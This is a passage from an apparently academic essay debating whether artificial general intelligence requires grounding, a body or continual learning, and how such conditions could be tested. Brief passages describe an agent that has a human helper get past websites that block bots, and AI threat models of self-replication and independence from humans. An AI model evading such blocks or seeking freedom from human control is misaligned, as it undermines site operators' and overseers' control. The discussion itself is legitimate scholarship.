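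Harnad also proposed a behavioural test of whether a system can distinguish, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. A current model that accepts images can pick a zebra out of a set of photographs and describe it, so it passes part of the test without a body, but it would fail on smells, such as that of a stable.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a similar thought experiment about language models in 2020. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the castaways. It handles small talk well, but then the castaway writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks for defence. The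 octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help.

Bender and Koller use the octopus story to predict that a system trained only on text will reveal its lack of understanding when asked about things it has never perceived. This prediction has not held up well. They thought the octopus could not explain how to build a coconut catapult, but language models often answer such questions plausibly, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. The octopus can learn only from two people's messages, while a model's training text includes a good deal of advice on problems such as bear attacks.

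The story also suggests that the octopus's messages would mean nothing to it even if every answer were perfect. Better test results can't refute this, because it concerns what connects words to things. Coelho Mollo and Millière find five kinds of connection that people call grounding:

- referential, between a representation and the thing it stands for
- sensorimotor, between a word and perceptions or movements
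- relational, between a word and other words
- communicative, between speakers who settle on what they mean
- epistemic, between a word and a store of facts

They argue that the octopus lacks referential grounding, and that senses alone would not provide it. Sensorimotor grounding links one internal representation to another, such as the word "dog" to a mental picture of a dog. We would still have to explain what makes that picture represent dogs.

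Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that whether a model's internal states represent things in the world depends on how those states came about. Suppose that people rate a model's answers during reinforcement learning and mark it down for putting the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Facts about Paris then help determine which internal states training preserves, and those states have the function of tracking Paris. A model trained only on text could be grounded in this way, while a model also trained on images might not be. The argument is weaker if the raters reward answers that merely sound right.

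*The Vector Grounding Problem* takes no position on whether language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) therefore asks what successful grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Reference isn't enough for understanding, since a dog's name tag refers to the dog and understands nothing. But successful grounding does at least remove the objection from the octopus thought experiment, which was meant to show that a system without perception can't even refer.

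### Brooks's case for perception and action

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that AI researchers were wrong to start with language and reasoning. In "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990) and "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), he pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that move and react to their surroundings, while people have been writing for only about 5,000 years. He inferred that perceiving and moving are the hard part, and that language and reasoning come fairly easily to a creature that can already do both.

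Brooks built his robots in layers. The lowest layer kept a robot from bumping into things. The next made it wander, and another made it head for places it could see. Each layer connected sensing to action quite directly, without a central model of the surroundings. A robot can locate a chair by looking again, so Brooks thought the world could serve as "its own best model". One robot from his laboratory wandered through offices collecting empty drinks cans. Ma and Narayanan take Brooks to mean that intelligence needs only perception and action, and that internal models just make it easier to achieve.

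Brooks was right that the supposedly simple abilities are hard to build. Robohub's *From disembodied bytes to robots that think and act like humans* reports that walking and finding food proved at least as difficult for engineers as the activities only humans can do. But engineers didn't have to follow evolution's order, since language models learned to write essays and prove theorems without first learning to walk. Looking at the world again also works only for what is already there. A bookkeeper deciding whether to send an invoice in December or January can't look at next year's tax bill, so they need some kind of model to predict it.

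### Ma and Narayanan's argument

Ma and Narayanan accept that intelligence needs contact with something outside a system's own symbols, but deny that it needs a body. Their argument has seven steps:

1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience.
2. Motivation requires treating some states as better than others. Symbols alone provide no such ranking, so it has to come from grounding.
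3. Prediction doesn't require grounding, since language models predict text very well from statistics.
4. To understand causes, an agent must act in an environment with consistent rules and observe the results.
5. To learn from experience, an agent needs a ranking of states, as in step 2, and a way to reach better ones.
6. None of these four properties requires a presence in physical space.
7. Intelligence therefore requires grounding but not embodiment.

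Their example is a language model with tools and a memory whose goal is to earn a certain amount of money online in a fixed time. It might sell code fixes or small programs, compare their earnings, and do more of whatever pays best. A human helper transfers the money and gets past websites that block bots, but acts only on the agent's instructions.

Chess programs pose a problem for step 2. They rank positions as better or worse, although the pieces stand for nothing outside the game. If the game itself provides the grounding, then nearly any program that keeps score is grounded, and the requirement rules out very little. If it doesn't, chess programs have motivation without grounding. Ma and Narayanan cite chess and Go programs as successful learners without bodies, which suggests that a game is enough, but they also say that the reward must be grounded in "real-world utility".

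A weaker form of step 4 is plausible. Lampinen and colleagues' network learned how to investigate causes without acting, so interaction may be necessary only for finding out what causes what in a new situation.

Step 6 is the most convincing, because software can already plan, act and learn in environments that exist only in a computer. Ma and Narayanan still expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build. They also accept that a body may be the only practical way to acquire an intuitive grasp of physics, but say that intelligence doesn't require such a grasp. That is reasonable for intelligence in some environment or other, but less so for human-level general intelligence, since nurses and plumbers use their grasp of physics all day.

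The two halves of the conclusion also depend on step 1 in different ways. The claim that a body is unnecessary requires only that anything with the four properties is intelligent. The claim that grounding is necessary also requires that nothing can be intelligent without motivation, causal understanding or learning. Ma and Narayanan examine five published definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's, and find that prediction alone satisfies none of them. But a system might combine prediction with something other than the four properties, such as deduction.

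Three of the list's properties closely resemble agency, understanding consequences and continual learning, so anyone who doubts that general intelligence requires these has no reason to accept the list. Chen and colleagues, for example, don't require a system to start anything on its own. Others will find the list too short. Markose, Prescott and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow and general intelligence*, write that many of the editors of a collection of papers on the subject trace the breadth of human intelligence to the need to keep a living body in balance. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just one long and difficult goal, and that a complex enough digital environment could supply others. They acknowledge that different definitions could lead to different conclusions.

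### Two arguments for requiring a body

In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which came out of an August 2025 workshop, Fellous and colleagues hypothesize, by contrast, that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for creating generally intelligent agents. They note that the only examples of intelligence everyone accepts have bodies, and that human abilities developed gradually from those of other animals. They suggest that language models may only be simulating general intelligence, and that embodiment may turn that simulation into real general intelligence.

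The first observation is weak evidence, because all the accepted examples of intelligence also have cells and parents. The second explains how our intelligence came about, which supports at most a causal claim. Fellous and colleagues also suggest thinking of intelligence broadly as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce. Intelligence in that sense requires a body almost by definition, but it isn't what people dispute when they ask whether a language model is generally intelligent.

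Tan and Jaiswal argue that AGI needs a body because language leaves out too much. The sentence "pork belly can be eaten" leaves unstated that the pork must be cooked and clean, and that the eater must have no allergy or religious objection. An explanation of when a banana is ripe enough to eat eventually relies on people having eaten bananas of that colour. These examples show that knowledge in text comes from people with bodies, but not that every reader must repeat the experience, since most of us know which mushrooms are poisonous without having tried them.

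Tan and Jaiswal's claim about evidence is better. No single test for AGI is generally accepted, so a system will count as AGI only when enough experts agree that it does. Tan and Jaiswal predicted that most discerning researchers would not be fully convinced until an AI had successfully controlled a robot in live, uncontrolled situations for an extended period. Everyday life is unpredictable and never repeats exactly, so stored answers would be of little use in such a trial, and success would be excellent evidence of general intelligence. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a clumsy hand or a slow motor might have caused it. A paralysed person would also fail. Some people, including Chen and colleagues, have been convinced that an AI has general intelligence without such a trial.

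Akila Kadambi and colleagues at UCLA distinguish a body's interactions with the outside world from its monitoring of its own states, such as tiredness or thirst. According to UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body.’*, they showed several leading models a few dots arranged to suggest a moving person. Some models didn't see a person, and one described a constellation of stars. When the researchers rotated the image by 20 degrees, even the best models failed. The researchers attribute human success to a lifetime of bodily experience. But they also report that newborns recognise such figures, and newborns have hardly any experience of moving around. The failures show a weakness in how the models see, but without comparing them with an AI system that has a body, we can't tell whether the lack of a body causes it.

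Their proposed remedy doesn't require a body either. They want AI systems to have lasting internal signals that track things like uncertainty and processing load and restrain what the systems do. Engineers could add such signals to software on a server.

### Imagining intelligence without a body

In *Nature*, Chen and colleagues call the view that intelligence requires a body an anthropocentric bias. They say that people would attribute intelligence to a disembodied alien that spoke to us by radio, or to a brain kept alive in a vat. They add that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that his physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence.

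In some of these cases the thinker has lost a body, and in others the thinker never had one.

| Case | Body now | Body in the past | Contact with the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Hawking | Yes, almost completely paralysed | Yes | Sight, hearing, machine-assisted speech |
| Brain taken from a person | No | Yes | Whatever signals the vat supplies |
| Brain grown in a vat | No | No | Whatever signals the vat supplies |
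| Disembodied alien | No | Unspecified | Radio messages |
| Chalmers's pure thinker | None it can sense | None it could sense | None |

Hawking is a good counterexample to the idea that intelligence requires moving and handling things. His case doesn't show whether intelligence requires a body, because he had one and grew up walking, seeing and touching like anyone else. In a comment at Daily Nous, Will Conner objected to comparing Hawking with a brain in a vat for much the same reason. A brain taken from an adult doesn't settle the question either, because a thinker might need a body to become intelligent but not to stay intelligent.

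The vat may also contain more of a body than it seems to. Thompson and Cosmelli (2012), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, argue that to keep such a brain working normally, the blood supply would have to respond from moment to moment to the needs of each part of the brain, and the brain would have to help regulate the equipment, as it normally regulates the heart and lungs. They conclude that the vat would amount to a surrogate body. Their subject is consciousness, and the conclusion matters less for intelligence, because a support system can be necessary without doing any of the thinking, just as a battery powers a calculator without doing the arithmetic. However, if the vat also supplied convincing sights and let the brain control simulated limbs, the brain would have a virtual body, which Fellous and colleagues would count as embodiment.

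Conner also argued that the real reason for requiring a body is that a general intelligence must respond adaptively to feedback from its environment. That requires interaction, which the alien could have through conversation. Daniel Story raised a different problem on the same page. Chen and colleagues start from a definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. If controlling a body is one of those tasks, the alien may be intelligent without being generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues could answer that motor control isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room for an exception. Hawking's case supports them, because nobody thought his intelligence became less general as he lost control of his muscles.

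The most extreme case is the pure thinker in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024), who has never had any senses, including a sense of their own body, and can't form mental images. Even the Weather Watchers, who can't act, can see the sky. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created fully grown in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs touching nothing. Avicenna thought the man would still know that he existed. Unlike a pure thinker, the man could see if someone uncovered his eyes.

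Chalmers argues that a being could think without ever having had senses, because we can conceive of such a being and nothing we know rules it out. It might judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. On many theories, thought depends on the senses, the body or the environment, but Chalmers finds these theories much more plausible for some thoughts than for all. The concept of red may depend on having seen red, but it is much harder to believe that the concept of two depends on having seen anything.

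A pure thinker could also think about itself and wonder what causes its thoughts. It couldn't fully grasp what red, pain or dancing is, and it couldn't think about water or Barack Obama in the usual way without some connection to them. Chalmers then gives it the ability to send and receive language. This "thinker/talker" still wouldn't fully grasp red, but it could refer to Obama because other people's use of his name traces back to him, much as most of us can refer to Aristotle.

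Chalmers uses the example only to rebut one argument against thought in language models, and doesn't claim that the models think. He accepts that a human born without any working senses would very probably never develop the ability to think, but this causal fact about people leaves open the possibility of other kinds of thinker. The pure thinker gives good reason to deny that all intelligence requires a body, and it looks like intelligence without the kind of grounding that Ma and Narayanan require. But the thinker/talker is a much better candidate for *general* intelligence than the pure thinker, which isn't a convincing example because it knows almost nothing specific about the world.

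### Kittens and people born blind

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment on learning through movement. They raised ten pairs of kittens, most of them in darkness until they were old enough for the experiment. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a striped drum, at opposite ends of a bar that turned on a central post. One kitten walked around in a harness, and the other rode in a small gondola that copied the first kitten's movements. Both saw nearly the same things, but only the first kitten changed what it saw by its own steps.

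After repeated sessions, the active kittens stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface and blinked at approaching objects, but the passive kittens did not. Held and Hein also placed the kittens on a bridge over a sheet of glass, with a solid-looking floor just below the glass on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The active kittens stepped down on the shallow side in all twelve trials, while the passive ones chose the two sides about equally often. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the passive kittens behaved normally too.

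Both kittens had bodies, although people often cite this experiment as evidence for embodiment. The experiment varied interaction and showed that kittens need it to learn to guide their movements by sight, but didn't test whether they need it for other kinds of knowledge. Children seem to need interaction to learn language too. One participant in a debate on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog notes that hearing children of deaf parents don't learn to speak from radio and television. The participant adds that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, needed no social interaction, although it trained on half a trillion words. The needs of children and kittens are therefore a poor guide to what every learner needs.

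Studies of people born blind test how much someone can know about appearances without seeing. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) compared 20 blind adults with two groups of sighted adults, one of 20 and one of 35. Participants ranked animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed about everything except colour, even though colour was the feature that sighted people found easiest to put into words. The blind participants seem to have worked out much of what they knew from the kind of animal. For example, they judged that bats have the texture of mammals but the shape of birds.

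A second study by Kim, Bedny and colleagues (2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but understood how colour works just as well. Both groups judged two bananas, or two stop signs, more likely to share a colour than two cars. They reasoned the same way about invented objects. The blind participants had gained a good theory of colour through language and inference, without experiencing it, much as Chalmers suggests for his thinker/talkers.

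Some evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. Chalmers cites work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues in which models trained only on text arranged colours and spatial directions internally in nearly the same way as models also trained on images. He also notes that the text-only version of GPT-4 usually did about as well on standardised written tests as the version trained on images. Blind people still have touch, hearing and a lifetime of moving around, so the studies of blind people show that general intelligence doesn't require sight, but leave open whether it requires at least one sense.

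### The argument from robots and animals

Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, has long contrasted what language models can write with what robots can do, and still did in 2026. Models pass law exams, he says, but nobody has built a household robot that understands its surroundings as well as a cat does, or that learns a new chore as quickly as a ten-year-old. He concludes that training on text leaves out most of what an intelligent system must know about the physical world. Chalmers quotes an earlier version of this argument from 2022, in which Jacob Browning and LeCun wrote that a language model's knowledge "begins and ends with more words".

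Robots still lag well behind. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that the Shanghai AI Laboratory released in October, describes the field as moving from narrow automation towards more general abilities. It treats reliability, working in real time and transferring skills from simulations to real machines as continuing challenges. But robots are no longer limited to repeating one routine. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that its model π0.5 could put away dishes and tidy bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data, although it didn't always succeed.

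Poor hardware explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. A person operating a robot by remote control can often get it to do chores that it can't do by itself, and in those cases the software must be what falls short. This supports LeCun's view that current AI lacks something important. It is less clear whether the missing ability is part of general intelligence. A cat can judge a jump very well without having human-level general intelligence, and Stephen Hawking had that intelligence even though he couldn't have cleared a table. Not knowing what would happen if you pulled out the bottom plate of a stack is different, because that is a failure to understand consequences.

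LeCun also compares amounts of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person many thousands of years to read. The figure suggests that video could teach a system a great deal that text doesn't. It can't show that general intelligence needs this much sensory data, because children born blind receive almost none of it through their eyes yet still grow up generally intelligent.

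LeCun's remedy does not necessarily require a body either. Tan and Jaiswal observe that his work on world models hardly mentions embodiment as a requirement for human-level AI. He wants systems to learn how the world behaves largely by watching it. In 2025 he and colleagues at Meta described V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan a robot arm's movements to pick up and place objects in laboratories where it had not trained.

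## Whether the criteria are too vague to measure

Whether a model with a notebook learns continually depends on what we count as the system, and verdicts about agency depend on similar choices. Defenders of performance definitions can therefore object that the three conditions are too vague to test, however plausible they sound. Their argument has five steps:

1. A definition of general intelligence is useful only if evidence can decide whether a system meets it.
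2. Nobody has agreed on a scale for understanding consequences, continual learning or agency, or on how much of each is enough.
3. If meeting a condition changes how a system behaves, testers can add that behaviour to a performance test, and the separate condition is unnecessary.
4. If meeting it changes nothing in the system's behaviour, nothing can reveal whether the system meets it.
5. The three conditions are therefore either unnecessary or untestable, and don't belong in the definition.

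Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, hold a strict version of step 1. They write that a definition nobody can measure is "not really much of a definition at all", and they want any goal for AI research to have a clear metric. Many useful words fail this standard. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but "alive" still distinguishes a cat from a stone. Chen and colleagues, quoted in Daily Nous, don't meet the standard either, since they accept that general intelligence has no "bright line" test. Even an exact definition can be impossible to measure, as with Legg and Hutter's formula, from which nobody can calculate a score. A weaker version of step 1 is reasonable, in which evidence must be able to count for or against a system and should settle the clear cases.

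### Arbitrary choices on both sides

Step 2 is true, but performance definitions have the same problem. OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work", and Rebecca Johnson, the evaluation researcher at Sydney, told Information Age that this contains a value judgement. What counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also described AGI as "generally smarter than humans". That phrase leaves open which humans, at which tasks, and with which tools and memory.

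*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) formally treats "is an AGI" as a relation, like "is taller than", between a system and several other things, including a set of tasks, a distribution that weights the tasks, and a resource budget. A claim that a system is an AGI is undefined, rather than false, if it leaves out the distribution.

Suppose one assistant scores 90 on written questions and 40 on jobs that last three months, while another scores 70 on both. The first assistant wins by 80 to 70 if written questions count for 80% of the total, but loses by 65 to 70 if they count for half. The order changes at 60%, and we can't use facts about the assistants to decide whether the weight should be above or below that. People will choose based on what they care about, and *Unsocial Intelligence* finds that definitions of AGI reflect a wide range of incompatible values.

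The three conditions remain unclear, and performance definitions still have a practical advantage because testers can usually produce a score once somebody has chosen the tasks and weights. A requirement for "agency" doesn't specify what testers should do.

Researchers have proposed scales for at least one of the conditions, continual learning, though. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues (2016) criticized most tests for measuring a system at a single moment, even though change is what sets adaptive systems apart. They suggested measuring how fast a system learns, how much it retains, how much old knowledge helps with new tasks, and how much tasks interfere with one another. One possible scale is the training time a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance.

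Bieger and colleagues also hold that any proper evaluation must address understanding, because a general system will meet situations its designers did not foresee. They say much less about how to evaluate it, and admit that most of their questions still lack good answers. They want a theory of tasks that would help evaluators build a suitable test for each system and purpose, and they think it is futile to look for a single test or a standard set of tests.

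### Comparing and measuring

Wang (2022) points out in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* that we can often compare two things without putting a number on either. If one bookkeeper learns faster than another and also forgets less, we can call the first a better learner without having a unit of learning. If a third learns faster than the first but forgets more, we can't rank those two until we decide how to weigh speed against memory. Mathematicians call such a ranking a partial order, because it leaves some pairs unranked.

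Wang also thinks that most tests measure the wrong quantity. If S(t) is a system's score at time t, then S′(t) is the rate at which the score is changing. Suppose two assistants take equally hard tests in three successive months:

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Second assistant | 60 | 70 | 80 |

A test held only in March can't distinguish the two assistants. But S′, the rate of change of the score, is zero for the first and ten points a month for the second. Wang calls the score "skill" and thinks its rate of change is closer to what people mean by intelligence.

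The rate of improvement is a natural measure of continual learning, but an assistant that already scores 100 has no room to improve. A rise from 60 to 70 may also be much easier than one from 80 to 90, so the rate depends on how the testers built their scale. Wang accepts that any choice of test problems introduces some bias, and concludes that each test adds evidence but none is conclusive.

### Unnecessary or untestable

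If behaviour can reveal whether a system learns continually, as step 3 implies, the condition is measurable, and the remaining objection is that it is redundant.

The continual learning condition isn't entirely redundant, because testers need it to know what to test. They will notice the second assistant's progress only if they give the test more than once and compare the results. How they combine the scores also matters, since an ordinary average lets strengths elsewhere make up for a failure to remember anything. A performance definition that tests for lasting improvement, and doesn't let other scores make up for its absence, requires continual learning even if it doesn't use the term.

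Step 4 is right about a property with no observable effects. If someone grants that a system predicts the results of its actions, adapts when they change and works out its answers by general methods, but insists that it lacks "real" understanding, no observation could show whether they are right. Goldfeder and colleagues leave subjective experience out of their own definition for a similar reason.

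But two systems may behave alike in every test so far and still differ in ways that will matter later. The two programs that advised a hospital, for example, gave the same answers until the mix of patients changed. Researchers can look for such differences by testing the systems in new circumstances or, as Block's example suggests they should, by examining how the systems work inside. Psychologists have long had to rely on such indirect evidence.

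### Construct validity

Nobody can observe a person's proneness to anxiety directly, and no single sign of it is decisive. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how a test might still measure a postulated attribute like this, which they called a construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that differences in its scores reflect the construct rather than something else.

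In their example, students' scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) The test may measure anxiety, but it may also measure academic ambition. So the researchers gather more evidence and find a pattern that anxiety explains but ambition doesn't. The scores have a correlation of 0.45 with how tense other students think the test-taker is, 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the test-taker's thinking, and almost none with career aims or social class.

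According to Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. When the network is small, the construct is vague. At first, people knew little more about temperature than that some things feel hotter than others. They accepted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch, then found that it gave more regular results and came to trust it over touch. Physicists later explained why it worked. People did not need an exact definition of temperature to start measuring it.

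Ideas about intelligence can change in the same way. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a tester who starts with seven measures. Vocabulary, arithmetic and two others correlate, while reaction time and the other two do not, so the tester concludes that intelligence is skill with words. The tester then finds that scores on a block puzzle, explained in mime, also correlate with the first four, and has to revise that conclusion. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using the research on human tests. They couldn't simply copy its results, however, because abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in AI systems.

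A property that can't be observed directly can still be tested through construct validation, but the standard is high. Cronbach and Meehl say that if a construct's predictions keep failing, its supporters can't go on claiming that their test measures it. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Calling continual learning a construct doesn't show that anyone has a good test of it.

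It also doesn't settle which construct to test. In another of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks on people, and another also includes hidden hostility. The same evidence may convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. Chen and Sutton are in a similar position, since a test that validly measured broad competence would not satisfy Sutton.

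### Turning a condition into a prediction

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a checklist for judging whether an AI evaluation measures what it is supposed to. Under the checklist, evaluators should define the property precisely and test its central features, not just superficial ones. Their results should agree with other measures of the same property and distinguish it from similar ones. Evaluators should also rule out other explanations for the results, such as memorisation.

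Suppose testers want to know whether a bookkeeping assistant learns continually. They count the model, its harness and its memory file as the system. They invent forty suppliers, so that the model can't have read about them, and give each a bad habit, such as billing twice under different invoice numbers. One copy works for three months. Another does the same work but starts every morning with an empty memory file. The testers predict that the first copy will catch more errors in the third month.

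If it catches 75 of the month's 100 errors and the other copy catches 30, neither easier invoices nor a better model can explain the gap, because both copies saw the same invoices and used the same weights. Each day begins with a new conversation, which rules out learning within a single conversation, and nobody else may write in the file, which rules out help from a person. The testers must also count false alarms, since an assistant could catch every error by querying every invoice.

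They could then examine the parts of learning that Bieger and colleagues list:

| Part of learning | What the testers do | What would count against the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Count the errors caught each week | The first copy never pulls ahead |
| Retention | Bring back a supplier after six weeks | It misses errors that it used to catch |
| Transfer | Add new suppliers with similar habits | It catches their errors no sooner than the other copy |
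| Interference | Add many suppliers with different habits | It does worse on the original forty |

The testers still have to choose how big a gap is enough. They might require half the improvement that human bookkeepers make on the same invoices, and somebody else might prefer two thirds, but both could check whether a system met either threshold.

If the first copy doesn't improve, Cronbach and Meehl would consider three explanations. The test may not measure continual learning, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the testers may have run the experiment badly, for instance because a file didn't save. The testers may revise the test or the theory, but they must then try the new version on fresh data, because otherwise they could explain away any result.

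### Moving the goalposts

Cronbach and Meehl's rule also helps when each side in the AGI dispute accuses the other of setting the wrong standard. According to Erika Johnson, Chen and colleagues complain that industry leaders demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody demands of individual people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that others have weakened the term, often as their commercial incentives grew. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, wrote in January 2026 that the term now "practically begs to be watered down".

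Both complaints may be fair to particular people, but the field never agreed on a single goal. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The later "coffee test", often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home. A chatbot could pass Turing's test, which involves no physical tasks, and fail the coffee test without anyone having changed their criteria.

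In 1950, Turing was already answering people who said that no machine would learn from experience or show initiative, so critics did not invent the three conditions to exclude language models.

People may also have good reasons to change a test. Suppose a critic said that only a generally intelligent machine could write a good essay, and now a model writes one. The critic can reasonably decide that essays were a poor test if they can say what the test missed and predict a different failure that nobody has checked yet. If they only add another requirement after every success, no result could change their mind. Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake. Someone who promised a machine that could do any office job, and now calls a model AGI because it passes exams, has made the goal easier after missing it.

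The remedy is for both sides to write down their criteria before they see the results. They would need to state the tasks, the people for comparison, the tools allowed, the pass mark, and what each side will concede if it is wrong. Marcus and Brundage did some of this when they drew up a list of ten tasks. Cotra proposes a very different milestone: a population of AI systems, with the robots and factories they need, that could keep making copies of itself if every human died. In January 2026 Cotra thought this more likely than not within ten years. The milestone is demanding and depends on how widely people have installed AI, but it would be hard to weaken.

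Written criteria can still be bad. Developers may train their models on any tasks that the two sides publish, so it would be safer to publish the rules and keep the questions secret. But written criteria would at least show who had changed their mind. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, says that waiting until AGI is obvious has not worked. She notes that serious people announced its arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

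### Whether the dispute is only verbal

In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in GPT-4. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. This suggests that the whole argument may be about what "general intelligence" means.

Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, takes an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. The question is whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to one side, behind it and to the other side. Once people have separated the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

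Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises entirely because people disagree about what a word means. People can test for this by no longer using the word and looking for a part of the original dispute that they still disagree about. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If they don't, it probably was, although a few basic concepts may be impossible to express in other words.

Suppose Chen and Sutton give up the words "intelligent" and "AGI". They can use G₁ for broad, strong performance and G₂ for the same performance together with the three conditions. They would still disagree about several things:

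- whether current language models can predict what will happen when they act
- whether a system that retains nothing from its own work could do a demanding job for a year
- whether training on human text is a good foundation for more capable systems

Evidence is relevant to all three, so their dispute is not only about the meaning of words. Agüera y Arcas and Bach might have less left to discuss, because one could mean something like G₁ by "AGI" while the other means the ability to learn a lot from very little.

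The constitutive claim disappears along with the word. If two people agreed on every fact about what G₁ and G₂ systems can do, they could still argue about which is *really* general intelligence. Chalmers thinks nothing important would depend on the answer, unless they were interested in the word itself. *Turing cycles* reaches a similar conclusion by describing human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense but not in another.

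Some choices of concept are still better than others. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael knows that whales have lungs and warm blood but still calls them fish. He and a biologist could agree on every fact about whales, but the biologist's grouping explains more. Chalmers therefore recommends asking what role we want a concept to play and which property plays it best. An employer who wants to know whether a system will cope with an unfamiliar job may find G₂ more useful, while someone comparing answers to medical questions may need only part of G₁.

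In *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, Vermeulen (2018) argues that accounts like Chalmers's miss some merely verbal disputes. This is a problem for a general theory, but it doesn't affect the factual disagreements that the method finds between Chen and Sutton.

### What a definition is for

Scientists can work with a vague concept if it leads to testable predictions. Cronbach and Meehl suggest preferring the construct that supports the most inferences most directly. On that view, researchers should keep the three conditions in the definition if systems that meet them succeed in many situations where other systems with the same test scores fail. If the conditions predict nothing beyond those scores, researchers can drop them.

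A contract needs a condition that a court can check, even if that condition is arbitrary. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly chose $100 billion in profits. An accountant can verify that figure, but a company could earn it with a very narrow product, and a generally intelligent system might earn nothing. Chalmers notes that the meaning of a word matters in such cases, even when the dispute is merely verbal, because somebody's rights depend on it.

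Laws and government policies need definitions that identify what the government is worried about. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) observed that companies and governments were making important decisions based on what they thought AGI would entail. Suppose a law required special safety checks for AGI and included continual learning in its definition. A developer could avoid the checks by switching off a model's memory, even though the model might be just as able to help someone attack a power grid. The law would work better if it named that ability.

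Toner lists several milestones that could replace "AGI" in such discussions, including AI that can carry out all AI research by itself, AI as adaptable as people, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. The second milestone is close to the learning condition and might put many people out of work. The third involves a lot of agency and would remove one reason for an AI system to keep people alive. A government might reasonably prepare for the second and third in quite different ways.

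### Replacing AGI

Toner thinks "AGI" was a useful term when every AI system was narrow and far from anyone's definition. Now that the best systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others, people use the term for very different things. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called "AGI" an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

Others object to AGI as a goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* that this goal worsens six common obstacles to choosing good goals, including an illusion that researchers agree on what they want. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI isn't a clear threshold that anyone could act on (summarised by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They expect AI's effects to depend on how it spreads over many years, not on a sudden breakthrough.

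Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, propose a new target called Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills.

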